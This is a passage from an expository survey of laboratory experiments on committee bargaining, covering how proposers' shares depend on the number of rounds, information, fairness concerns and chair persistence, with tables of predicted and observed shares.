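3. In round 1, if the proposer cannot be next, each of the others expects 11/24, so the proposer keeps 13/24, or 54%. If one of the others cannot be next, that member expects 1/12, and the proposer keeps 11/12, or 92%.

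Agranov and colleagues also used shorter games to find out where people's reasoning failed. Suppose members 1, 2 and 3 will propose in that order. As in the earlier fixed rotation, whoever proposes should take everything, so the two-round game replaces member 3's turn with fallbacks of 5% each for members 1 and 2 and 90% for member 3. The one-round game also replaces member 2's turn, with fallbacks of 5% each for members 1 and 3 and 90% for member 2.

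In every version, member 3 will vote yes for the smallest share. This is obvious in the one-round game, because member 3's fallback is only 5%. In the two-round game, member 3's fallback is 90%, so member 3 seems to need a large offer, but member 3 will never receive that 90% if member 2 gets to propose.

The table shows the first proposer's share when the first proposal passed. Caltech students did not play the versions with less information.

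| Game | Predicted | Caltech | Irvine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 95% | 70% | 61% |
| Two rounds | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Three rounds, next proposer known | 100% | 50% | 43% |
| Three rounds, one of the others ruled out as next | 92% | Not played | 44% |
| Three rounds, first proposer ruled out as next | 54% | Not played | 43% |
| Three rounds, nothing known | 67% | Not played | 41% |

Knowing more about the next proposer made almost no difference to the proposer's share at Irvine, although theory predicts shares between 54% and 100% in the three-round games there. Adding rounds reduced the proposer's share at both universities, but theory predicts almost no change.

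The next table shows how this happened by counting all first proposals, including those that failed. For three-round games, it covers only those in which the members knew that someone other than the first proposer would propose next.

| University and rounds | Proposals that paid only one partner | Of these, paid the more expensive partner | All proposals with equal shares for everyone included |
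|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech, one | 86% | 0% | 15% |
| Caltech, two | 86% | 12% | 25% |
| Caltech, three | 77% | 25% | 60% |
| Irvine, one | 68% | 1% | 14% |
| Irvine, two | 74% | 65% | 51% |
| Irvine, three | 52% | 46% | 83% |

In the one-round game, proposers almost always identified the player whose vote cost least and kept well over half the prize. In the two-round game, the 90% fallback misled most Irvine proposers who chose one partner. In the three-round game, they did little better than if they had picked a partner at random.

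Voters had similar difficulty. In one-round games, members in a strong position were much more likely than those in a weak one to reject an offer of the same size. In three-round games, this difference was smaller at Caltech and disappeared at Irvine. Inequality had no clear effect on votes in the one-round games, but in the three-round games members at both universities were more likely to reject unequal proposals, even when their own share was the same.

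Given how people voted, a selfish proposer in a three-round game could do little better than split equally with one partner. Agranov and colleagues estimate that at Caltech a selfish proposer would have done best by keeping 76% in one-round games, 69% in two-round games and 53% in three-round games. At Irvine the figures were 73%, 59% and 51%.

### Why uncertainty can lead to equal shares

Agranov and colleagues explain this with a model of a proposer who has no idea how much a partner will demand. Suppose the partner's minimum is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum of at least half the prize. Within that range, the chance of acceptance is proportional to the offer, *x*. Let *d* be the share the proposer expects after a rejection. The proposer then chooses *x* to maximise:

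*x*(1 − *x* − *d*)

The best offer is *x* = (1 − *d*)/2. If *d* is zero, the proposer splits equally with one partner. If *d* is 0.2, the proposer keeps 60% and offers 40%.

Splitting the same offer between both members would be less effective, because the proposer needs only one of their votes. An offer to both can still be attractive if the proposer knows that one of them would accept a small offer but doesn't know which one.

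The model fits the results only if proposers give little thought to what happens after a rejection, or are too pessimistic about it. In the three-round games with a different, known next proposer, the first proposer received about 26% on average after a rejection. For *d* = 0.26, the formula gives an optimal share of 63% for the proposer, more than most proposers tried to keep.

The fallbacks also changed with the number of rounds. They were 5%, 5% and 90% in the one-round and two-round games, but zero for everyone in the three-round games. Some people may have chosen equal shares in the three-round games because all members had the same fallback. This cannot explain the rise from 14% to 51% at Irvine between the one-round and two-round games, which used the same three fallbacks.

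### Fairness, rejection and talk

People's concern for fairness seems to depend on who would lose out. Frechette and colleagues found that members cared mainly about their own share and readily voted for proposals that gave two others nothing. In *Multilateral Bargaining over the Division of Losses* (Kim and Lim, 2019), groups of three and five divided a loss. Under majority rule, groups of three usually put the whole loss on one member, while groups of five put it on one member or split it between two. A proposer's best outcome in this game is to lose nothing, and the proposer can offer the same to enough partners to win. The results show that members had little concern for the people left out, but they do not show whether proposers want to be fair to their partners.

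Fear of rejection better explains why partners receive so much. Frechette and colleagues point to experiments in which one person divides money and offers much less because the other cannot refuse. But this fear is not always accurate. Proposers in their closed-rule groups could have safely earned more by taking a larger share, whereas the equal splits in Agranov and colleagues' three-round games were nearly the best response to how people actually voted.

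Both proposers and voters are affected when people struggle to reason ahead, because a member who overestimates a weak bargaining position will reject a low offer. In *Competing for Proposal Rights*, people could spend resources to improve their chance of proposing. Proposers often did not keep the largest share, and further experiments suggested that people failed to think beyond the immediate stage.

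Discussion may have helped Eavey and Miller's committees resist the setter, and straw votes helped Plott and Levine's group find the Condorcet winner. But communication does not always make proposers more generous. Members who can talk privately can also tell a proposer how little they would accept. *Persistence of Power* (Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman, 2016) cites two experiments on communication, by Agranov and Tergiman (2014) and Baranski and Kagel (2015), in which groups often reached the division that stationary strategies predict.

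### Unequal fallbacks and keeping the chair

When fallbacks are unequal and the game is otherwise simple, proposers tend to seek votes from members with lower fallbacks, who should accept less. Agranov and colleagues report that Diermeier and Sean Gailmard found a slight tendency of this kind in a one-round experiment. Luis Miller, Maria Montero and Christoph Vanberg found that proposers in a game without a fixed end more often left out the member with the higher fallback.

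*Persistence of Power* reports an experiment on what happens when a successful proposer can keep the chair for the next budget. Under one rule, a proposer kept the chair by passing a budget. Under another, the members voted separately after each budget on whether the proposer would keep the chair. Under a third, a new chair was chosen at random each time.

Chairs tended to stay in power under both rules. If strategies ignore the past, theory predicts that the chair will last indefinitely under the first rule but lose the separate vote under the second. The same partners often stayed together from one budget to the next, with similar shares, and many majorities included everyone. Members rewarded those who had treated them well and punished those who had not.

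Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman show that members can sustain such arrangements by remembering only who last broke the expected pattern. This supports Cho and Duggan's concern about assuming stationary strategies, at least for committees that meet repeatedly.

### The outvoted member as the next proposer

No experiment seems to have tested the rule that the outvoted member proposes next. Fiorina and Plott's committees provide the closest evidence, since they could also reopen decisions and needed a majority to stop. Their results suggest that groups under such rules can get close to a Condorcet winner without a formal rotation. But anyone could propose, so a member who disliked the standing decision could not keep the floor and prevent an adjournment vote.

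Goel and Lee's process may require less foresight than dividing a budget over several rounds, because members following truthful bargaining vote sincerely between alternatives. Deciding when to stop is harder. A laboratory test could set the standing decision at 6 in the running example, make C the proposer, and record whether C proposes 4 or repeatedly moves to end the bargaining. Paying members less for each additional vote would also show whether A and B hold out for 4 or give in.
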